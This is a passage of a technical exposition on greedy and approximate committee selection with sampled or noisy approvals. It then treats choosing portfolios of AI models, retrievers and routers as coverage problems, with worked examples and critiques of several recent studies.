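Errors in the estimates add up over the rounds. If every estimated gain is within ε/2 of the true one, each pick falls short of the best available gain by at most ε. With this loss included, the greedy proof guarantees a final coverage of at least (1 − 1/e)(OPT − kε), measured as a share of the electorate. The error in each round must therefore be small compared with OPT/k. *Maximizing approximately k-submodular functions* (2021) reports a similar condition for scores that are only approximately submodular.

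The guarantee therefore requires many queries. For 1,000 candidates, eight seats, lists of 20 and 95% confidence, Lindeboom and colleagues state that 432,920 queries secure 85% of the usual guarantee. Their formula gives ten times as many. Even that is too few, because the proof treats ε as a number of voters at one step and as a share of the electorate at another. If the best committee covers 80% of voters, the corrected calculation gives about 1.5 billion queries. Asking every voter about every candidate would take fewer queries unless there were more than 1.5 million voters.

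Estimating gains less precisely might reduce the number of queries. The method in *A Threshold Greedy Algorithm for Noisy Submodular Maximization* (2023) only has to establish whether a candidate's gain is above or below a threshold. Quotas increase the number of queries. Lindeboom and colleagues adapt Filmus and Ward's modified swaps to short lists. The number of queries again grows as m log m, but they estimate it at about 950 billion for the same example.

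### Short lists in practice

Lindeboom and colleagues tested their algorithms on 18 discussions from the platform Polis and on 100 synthetic elections with 1,000 voters and 400 candidates. They report figures for committees of eight and found similar results for other sizes. In the Polis data, participants had seen 18.2% of the statements on average. The researchers counted missing and neutral answers as disapproval, and removed statements that more than half the voters approved because these made high coverage too easy.

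With all the answers available, the better of greedy selection and modified swaps covered 6.3% more Polis voters than the eight most approved statements did. Both algorithms covered around 80% of voters in that case. With only one list of 20 statements per voter, they still reached 85% to 95% of that coverage, or roughly 68% to 76% of voters.

For a discussion about Uber with 197 statements and 1,921 participants, the theoretical bound for modified swaps requires 711 million lists per voter to secure 95% of the usual guarantee. In the experiments, however, five lists per voter gave about 95% of the full-information coverage on average.

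The synthetic elections are a weak test of whether the algorithms learn how candidates' supporters overlap. Each election starts from a central ballot that approves 8.9% of the candidates and redraws 69.3% of every voter's answers at random. About 35 candidates therefore have the support of 37% of voters each, the rest have about 6%, and approvals of different candidates are independent. Almost any eight of the popular candidates cover about 97% of voters, so an algorithm only has to identify the popular candidates. It would have trouble learning more from one list per voter, with about five voters per list in each round. The Polis discussions are more informative, but their ballots partly reflect which statements the platform showed to each voter, because unseen statements are treated as disapproved.

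### When recorded approvals are wrong

Voters may also misread a statement or click the wrong button. Lindeboom and colleagues assume that each answer is wrong with probability p, which is less than 1/2, and that asking again gives a new, independent chance of error. One can then repeat every question and take the majority answer. To make all n × m majorities correct with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to ask each question

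2 ln(nm/δ)/ln(1/(4p(1 − p)))

times, rounded up. For the discussion about Uber, with 10% of answers wrong and 95% confidence, this is 32 times. Greedy selection then works with correct ballots and keeps its full guarantee.

They also prove that the number of queries must be at least on the order of n × m. Their proof uses elections in which even the best committee has a handful of supporters and most voters approve nobody. If a few of those voters turned out to approve some obscure candidates, a different committee would win, so an algorithm has to ask nearly every voter about nearly every candidate. The bound holds even if all answers are correct. So many queries are therefore needed mainly because the best committee has so few supporters, and sampling can avoid them when the best committee covers a sizeable share of the electorate.

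A more practical weakness of repeating a question is that it doesn't correct errors that stay the same. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024) distinguishes these from errors that change each time one asks. A voter who has misunderstood a statement, for example, will probably give the same wrong answer 32 times.

#### Greedy selection on uncorrected answers

Suppose we record each answer once, 10% of answers are wrong, and the electorate is large enough for chance variation to average out. Greedy selection removes every voter recorded as approving a committee member, but some covered voters remain because their approvals were recorded wrongly. A voter who approves exactly one member is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 as likely to remain as a voter who approves none, and a voter who approves two is 1/81 as likely.

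Greedy selection therefore ranks candidates as if a voter with one approved committee member counted 1/9 as much as a voter with none, and a voter with two counted 1/81 as much. False approvals of the remaining candidates hardly affect the ranking, because they add about the same amount to every candidate's gain. The result is greedy selection for another of Thiele's methods, with weights 1, 1/9, 1/81 and so on.

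With r = p/(1 − p), voters who are already covered can distort a candidate's gain by at most r times their number. Step (3) of the greedy proof becomes

gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ ≥ (OPT − gᵢ)/k − r × gᵢ

For eight seats, this gives the following guarantees.

| Wrong answers | Weight of a voter with one approved member | Guaranteed share of OPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 65.6% |
| 1% | 1/99 | 63.6% |
| 5% | 1/19 | 55.6% |
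| 10% | 1/9 | 46.8% |
| 20% | 1/4 | 32.6% |

If we know the error rate, we can remove this bias without asking anyone twice. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. For each voter, we assign every committee member a factor of 1.125 if the voter seems to reject that member and −0.125 if the voter seems to approve, then multiply the factors to get the voter's score. The expected score is 1 for a voter who approves no member and 0 for anyone else, so the average score estimates the share of voters left out. These scores vary more than a simple count, so with 50 candidates and five seats, the sample has to grow from about 3,650 voters to about 14,600.

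In the experiments by Lindeboom and colleagues, uncorrected errors reduced coverage much less than the table allows. With complete ballots and 10% of answers wrong, coverage was 95% to 97% of what the algorithms achieved with correct answers. True approvals made up about 9% of the Polis answers, so more than half of the recorded approvals must have been false. When errors were combined with short lists, coverage fell to between 70% and 80% of the full-information level with one list per voter, and rose to between 85% and 95% with five. Lindeboom and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee for this combination.

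#### Errors that do not average out

Errors in single answers partly cancel out across voters, but greedy selection does much worse when the errors affect a committee's total score. In *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (2016), each observed score is off by a random percentage. Once a committee's score is large, the error in the total can exceed what any one candidate adds. If weak candidates greatly outnumber strong ones, a weak candidate with a favourable error is then likely to get the next seat. The share of OPT that greedy selection guarantees falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows, even if no voter approves more than one candidate.

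Errors in ballots may not be independent either, for example if someone creates fake accounts to support a candidate. Even then, if at most 2% of ballots contain errors of any kind, the recorded coverage of every committee is within 2 points of its true coverage. By the same reasoning as for samples, greedy selection then ends at most about 3.3 points below its usual guarantee, regardless of who caused the errors or which candidates they favour.

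## Choosing a few AI models that together cover many tasks

A company that uses AI models may want to keep only a few, since it has to test, pay for and maintain each one. If different models succeed on different tasks, the company can choose them as if it were electing a committee. Each model is a candidate, and each task is a voter that approves every model that solves it. The models the company keeps are its portfolio, and the portfolio's coverage is the number of tasks that at least one of its models solves.

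### Translating models and tasks into an election

Suppose the company has tested three models on 12 tasks and can keep two.

| Model | Tasks it solves | Number solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 8 | 8 |
| B | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| C | 1 and 9 to 12 | 5 |

A and B are the most accurate models, but B solves nothing that A doesn't, so together they cover only 8 tasks. B and C cover 11, and A and C cover all 12. Greedy selection finds the best pair here. It picks A first and then C, because C adds four tasks and B adds none.

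Instead of collecting ballots, someone has to run every model on every task and check the answers, which produces the same grid of ones and zeros as in an election. If the tasks are a random sample of the work the company expects, the earlier calculation of sample sizes applies, with tasks in place of voters. Tasks that come up often or matter more can have a larger weight.

Many tasks have no clear pass mark. A summary, for example, might receive a score between 0 and 1. We can define a portfolio's score on such a task as the highest score any of its members achieves. This is still weighted coverage. If scores come in steps of 0.1, we replace each task with ten voters of weight 0.1, one for each threshold from 0.1 to 1. Each voter approves every model that reaches its threshold, so seven voters approve a model that scores 0.7, and a portfolio whose best score is 0.7 covers the same seven.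 Greedy selection therefore keeps its 1 − 1/e guarantee for graded scores.

### Members that complement each other

The same approach works for parts of an AI system. Many systems use a component called a retriever to find documents before they answer a question. In *Retriever Portfolios*, Stouras, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) choose a few retrievers from 360 candidates, using four collections of questions that range from trivia to problems that combine facts from several documents. The candidates are variants of three search methods. Two look for passages that resemble the question but not each other, and the third follows names that appear in both the question and the documents. A retriever's score on a question is the share of the reference documents it finds with four passages.

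Stouras and colleagues ran greedy selection on training questions and measured the results on separate test questions. A portfolio's score on each question was the highest score any of its members got on that question.

| Retrievers | Share of reference documents found |
|---|---|
| First greedy pick alone | 49.1% |
| Five with the highest average scores | 49.2% |
| Five from greedy selection | 59.4% |

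The five retrievers with the highest averages were mostly close variants of one method, so they failed on the same questions. Greedy selection passed over many of these variants for weaker retrievers that succeeded on other questions. Its fourth pick had an average training score of 49.9%, compared with 60.6% for its first. Two greedily chosen retrievers together found more of the reference documents than the best single retriever did, even when that retriever returned 20 passages.

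In other applications, the voters are people's opinions. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. The data contain 89,193 votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. A leaderboard uses such votes to give each model a score, then ranks the models by score. The larger the gap between two models' scores, the higher the predicted chance that the higher-scoring one wins.

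Moondra and colleagues fitted one global ranking to all the votes and 388 others to groups of votes that share a language, a language family, a type of task or a combination of these. They treated every ranking as a candidate and every vote as a voter. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough chance of winning, apparently at least 65% in their main comparison. The global ranking covers 21% of the votes, while five rankings chosen by greedy selection together cover over 96%. They conclude that almost all users belong to one of five "preference clusters".

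The 96% is much weaker evidence for such clusters than it seems, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings favoured its winner, and nobody has to choose the ranking in advance. Suppose we put the 52 models in random order five times, with large gaps between their scores. Each ranking places a vote's winner above its loser with probability 1/2, so all five are wrong with probability 1/32, and together they would cover about 97% of the votes. With similarly large gaps, a single ranking and its exact reverse would cover every possible vote.

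Many of the candidate rankings may be close to random. A group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking of up to 52 models, so chance can produce large gaps between scores. Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings. A better test would assign each new vote to a ranking beforehand, for example by language, and count how often that ranking predicts the winner.

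Language probably affects which models people prefer. Rankings for single languages separated the models much more sharply than rankings for random groups of votes. For example, Grok-4 came third globally but last when ranked by votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, such as Arabic and Hausa.

Moondra and colleagues also choose portfolios of models. Each voter compared only two models, so they estimate the voter's opinion of the other 50. For each vote, they give more weight to the rankings that predicted it well, then use the weighted rankings to estimate the chance that another model would have done at least as well as the winner. A model covers the vote if this chance is at least 80%. They report that six models chosen this way cover twice as many votes as the top six in the global ranking.

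Their detailed results give coverage of 20.9% for the global top six, 39.3% for six models chosen by an integer program and 61.1% for six chosen by greedy selection. These figures don't seem to use the same measure of coverage. Adding models can't lower coverage, but DeepSeek-R1 alone covers 29.5% of the votes in the greedy results, while the global top six, which includes it, is listed at 20.9%. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much better the chosen portfolios are.

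### When each candidate has to be produced first

Unlike the examples so far, *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) considers candidates that don't exist yet. A developer wants to offer models that strike different balances between aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A preference is a list of weights on these aims that add up to 1. Each preference is a voter, and it approves any model whose weighted score is close enough to the best achievable one. The developer needs a portfolio in which every voter approves at least one model, so this is a set cover problem with infinitely many voters.

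Producing a model for every preference would be far too expensive, but a developer can use the scores of a few models to bound how much another could add. Suppose a model trained only for helpfulness scores 10 on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness, and one trained only for harmlessness scores 6 and 10. If the two aims are weighted equally, the models average 7 and 8. If 10 is the highest achievable score on each aim, no model can average more than 10, so the second model achieves at least 80% of the best possible score. A developer who accepts a 20% loss doesn't need a third model for this preference.

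Kim and colleagues' method, PALM, lays a grid over the possible preferences. For a given point on the grid, it produces a new model only when it can't show that an existing one is good enough. At the end, it uses the greedy algorithm for set cover to remove redundant models. The table shows the largest portfolios they report for each of four tests.

| Test | Aims | Preferences on the grid | Models produced | Models kept |
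|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 2 | 13 | 6 to 13 | 3 |
| Safety Alignment | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11 to 12 | 5 |

Kim and colleagues compare these portfolios with equally large ones based on evenly spaced or random preferences. PALM's portfolios usually lose less on the preference they serve worst, partly because evenly spaced preferences can lead to almost identical models. In the safety test, a model with equal weights on both aims gave nearly the same answer to one question as a model with all the weight on a single aim. The comparison somewhat favours PALM, though, because it produces up to four times as many models as it keeps, while the other two methods produce only the models they keep. The tests also score helpfulness and similar qualities automatically, so they don't measure how satisfied real users would be.

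### How close greedy selection comes to the best portfolio

In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) tested greedy selection on eight language models small enough to run on a single graphics card. They used 200 to 300 questions from each of four benchmarks: ARC-Challenge for science, HellaSwag for choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, GSM8K for school mathematics, and MMLU for 57 academic subjects. Starting with one default model, greedy selection added one to seven others, with the aim of covering as many as possible of the questions that the default missed.

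Across 1,120 comparisons (seven portfolio sizes, four benchmarks and 40 ways of splitting the questions), greedy selection averaged 99.7% of the optimum and never fell below 84.9%. Greedy selection is always optimal when it adds one model, and also when it adds all seven, because there is only one way to do so. Without these cases, the average is still about 99.6%.

The chosen models did less well on questions that weren't used to select them. Shihab and colleagues compared greedy selection with 200 random choices of two additional models.

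| Benchmark | Random pairs that greedy selection beat on new questions |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 78% |
| MMLU | 74% |
| GSM8K | 57% |
| HellaSwag | 50% |

Greedy selection had no advantage on HellaSwag, since a method no better than random choice would also beat about half of the random pairs. This is probably because there were too few questions. The greedy pairs solved on average 18.2% of the new questions after the default model had failed, and nine in ten random pairs solved between 14.6% and 20.8%. With only 150 questions used to choose the pairs, chance alone typically shifts such a figure by about three points. The pairs are so similar that the one with the highest coverage in the sample may have been lucky. An exact method would have the same problem, so more questions would help more than a better algorithm.

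With so few models, one can check every portfolio. Shihab and colleagues never have more than 35 possible sets of a given size, and even Moondra and colleagues' 52 models allow only about 20 million sets of six, so Feige's limit doesn't prevent finding the best set. Greedy selection becomes useful for larger pools such as the 360 retrievers, which allow 49 billion sets of five.

Even then, 63% is a floor for the worst possible grid of results and not a forecast. One strong model raises this floor considerably. Suppose greedy selection's first pick covers a share a of OPT, the coverage of the best k models. Each of the other k − 1 picks still removes at least a k-th of the remaining shortfall, so greedy selection covers at least

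1 − (1 − a)(1 − 1/k)^(k − 1)

of OPT. Shihab and colleagues quote results from LLMRouterBench, a large benchmark on which the best single model solves 68.0% of the tasks and at least one model solves 91.6%. No portfolio can cover more than 91.6%, so the best model alone achieves at least 74% of OPT. For a portfolio of five, the formula then guarantees at least 89% of the best possible coverage, compared with 67% from the general guarantee.

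### Picking the right model for each task

Coverage is only an upper bound on performance because it counts a task as solved if any member solves it. A user usually wants one answer and doesn't know which model will get it right. A router is a program that reads the prompt and picks a model for the user.

Suppose the company keeps models A and C, which together solve all 12 tasks. Tasks 1 to 6 are about mathematics and tasks 7 to 12 are about programming, and the router can recognise only the subject. A solves all six mathematics tasks, so the router should send mathematics to A. A solves only programming tasks 7 and 8, while C solves 9 to 12, so the router should send programming to C. The company then solves 10 of the 12 tasks, compared with eight using A alone, and no router that sees only the subject can do better. If knowing the subject didn't help predict which model will succeed, the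 best router would always pick A.

Shihab and colleagues prove that, in general, the best possible router using a given kind of information does at least as well as the best single model and no better than the portfolio's coverage. A router that learns from examples, however, can do worse than the best single model. In their tests, the strongest router was a language model trained to predict from the prompt which of the eight models would answer correctly.

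| Benchmark | Best single model | Best router | At least one model correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 7.6% |

These gains amount to four, eight, three and seven questions. Shihab and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals that account for choosing the best of several routers after seeing the results. On all four benchmarks, the interval for the best router's gain includes zero.

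Part of the gap probably comes from lucky guesses. Three of the benchmarks have four answer choices per question. If eight models all guessed at random, each would be right 25% of the time, but at least one would be right 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%, of the time. No router could predict which one. Some of the eight models seem close to guessing. TinyLlama got 24% of the ARC-Challenge questions right. On MMLU, it was right and the best model wrong on 11.3% of all questions, compared with the 9.8% expected from random guessing. Guessing can't explain the whole gap, because GSM8K requires a number as the answer and still has a gap of 20 points.

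Studies with more routers have found similar limits. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On one of them, RouterBench, the accuracies of the top 15 differ by only 0.23 percentage points, and all are far below the portfolio's coverage. The paper's explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are generally good and have trouble predicting which model will solve a particular question. The results from LLMRouterBench fit this explanation.

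| Method on LLMRouterBench | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Random model for each task | 48.8% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1% |
| At least one model correct | 91.6% |

The best router closes 17% of the gap between the best single model and full coverage. Using the best model for each dataset would close 22%, so a company whose tasks fall into clear categories might do well with one fixed model per category.

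Routing can still save money. Shihab and colleagues tested four methods that take costs into account. By sending some questions to cheaper models, these methods matched or slightly exceeded the best single model's average accuracy at 62% to 78% of its cost.

One can also run several models and choose among their answers. This works well if a program can recognise a correct answer, as tests can for some software and proof checkers can for formal mathematics. The portfolio then solves every task it covers, but every model in it has to be run. Without such a check, choosing is difficult. When Shihab and colleagues took the most common answer among their eight models, accuracy was lower than the best model's on all four benchmarks. Using a program to judge the answers gained two points on ARC-Challenge but nothing on the other three.

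Stouras and colleagues had more success by combining routing and judging. Their router selects three of four retrievers, a language model writes an answer from each one's documents, and another call to the model picks the best answer. With Gemma 3 as the language model, this gave the exact reference answer to 46.4% of the questions, compared with 42.4% for the best single retriever. With Llama 3.1, the figures were 47.4% and 40.3%. Some of the improvement may come from the portfolio getting three attempts at every question, while a single retriever gets one.

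### Coverage from repeated attempts

Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so a model may fail a task and then solve it on the next attempt. If it solves a task with probability p, it succeeds at least once in r independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r. With p = 0.3 and nine attempts, this is 96%. If nine identical copies of the model were each tested once on many such tasks, each would solve about 30% and together they would cover about 96%, so they would look like specialists with different strengths.

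In *More Programs or More Rolls?*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much coverage comes from such repetition. They used one language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, throughout and varied the program that organises its work. The simplest program calls the model once for an answer. Other language models wrote more elaborate programs, which for example check a draft or choose among several answers by vote. Xu and colleagues ran the simple program and eight of the elaborate ones three times each on 386 mathematics problems. For comparison, they also ran nine identical copies of the simple program three times each.

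| Runs per problem | Coverage of different programs | Coverage of identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.45% | 98.24% |
| 9 | 98.70% | 98.63% |
| 15 | 98.70% | 98.69% |
| 27 | 98.70% | 98.70% |

With three runs, both columns contain only the simple program, so the difference of 0.2 points is due to chance. The differences in the next two rows are even smaller. The comparison by runs also favours the elaborate programs, because one of their runs can call the model several times.

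The programs did differ in consistent ways, but mostly in their weaknesses. On 100 problems, at least one elaborate program did worse than the simple one in all three runs. The elaborate programs had a consistent advantage on only one problem, and only because of formatting. The correct answer was 12, and the scoring program rejected "12th grade" from the simple program but accepted the same words in the format the others used. A router trained to choose among the programs picked the simple one for every problem, so it did no better than the simple program alone.

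Different programs may still be useful despite these results. The simple program already solved 95.85% of the problems, which left little room for improvement. Three runs are also too few to detect even large differences. Xu and colleagues simulated a case in which two specialists could raise accuracy by 17.5 points, and their test never detected this with three runs but always did with ten. Different language models may also complement each other more than different programs for the same model do.

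To reduce the influence of luck on the choice of portfolio, one can test every model several times and count a task as solved only if the model usually succeeds. In the example with p = 0.3, requiring a copy to succeed in at least four of five attempts lowers the chance that at least one of the nine copies passes from 96% to 25%. Anyone who plans to run several models on each task should also compare the portfolio with the best single model given the same number of attempts, or preferably the same budget.

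### Two or more capable models for each task

A company may want more than one capable model for a task, in case a provider has an outage or withdraws a model. It can then count each task up to ℓ times, once for every portfolio member that solves it. The total is

the sum over all tasks of min(ℓ, number of members that solve the task)

and maximising it is the multi-coverage problem. With ℓ = 1, this is ordinary coverage. With ℓ = k, the limit never applies, so the k most accurate models win.

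In the example with 12 tasks and two seats, setting ℓ = 2 changes the winner from A and C to A and B. A and B score 15, because seven tasks count twice and one counts once. A and C score 13, although they cover every task. Multi-coverage gives a second model for a task as much weight as the first, which may be more than the company wants. If a second model counts only half, as in Thiele's proportional method, A and C win again with 12.5 against 11.5.

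For multi-coverage, greedy selection still guarantees no more than 1 − 1/e of the best total in general. *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* shows this by duplicating the candidates. For example, the 27 voters in the earlier election could be tasks, and each of the six candidates could be a model available in two equivalent versions. The company wants six models, with ℓ = 2. Choosing both versions of X, Y and Z would solve every task twice, for a total of 54. If every tie is broken against X, Y and Z, greedy selection picks both versions of R1, R2 and R3 and reaches 38. This is 70.4% of the best total, the same share as in the original election.

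Solving a linear program and rounding the result does better. Its guaranteed share of the best total is

1 − ℓ^ℓ e^(−ℓ)/ℓ!

| Times a task can count (ℓ) | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 72.9% |
| 3 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 82.5% |
| 10 | 87.5% |

The formula comes from the random selection that the rounding step imitates. Suppose ℓ = 2 and the linear program splits two seats into many small fractions among the models that solve a task. If we select each model with a probability equal to its fraction, the number of selected models that solve the task approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2. The chance of selecting none is 13.5%, and the chance of selecting exactly one is 27.1%. In the other 59.4% of cases, we select two or more, and the task counts twice. On average it counts 0.271 + 2 × 0.594 ≈ 1.46 times, which is 72.9% of 2. As ℓ grows, the number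 of selected models varies less relative to its mean, so a smaller share of them exceeds the limit and goes uncounted.

The paper also proves that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to guarantee more. The conjecture is roughly that, for a certain kind of puzzle, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which one can satisfy almost all the constraints from those in which one can satisfy almost none.

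For a small pool of models, the company can have a solver look for the best portfolio directly instead of relying on any of these guarantees. It only needs to change the integer program for coverage so that xᵢ can take any whole value from 0 to ℓ, not just 0 or 1.
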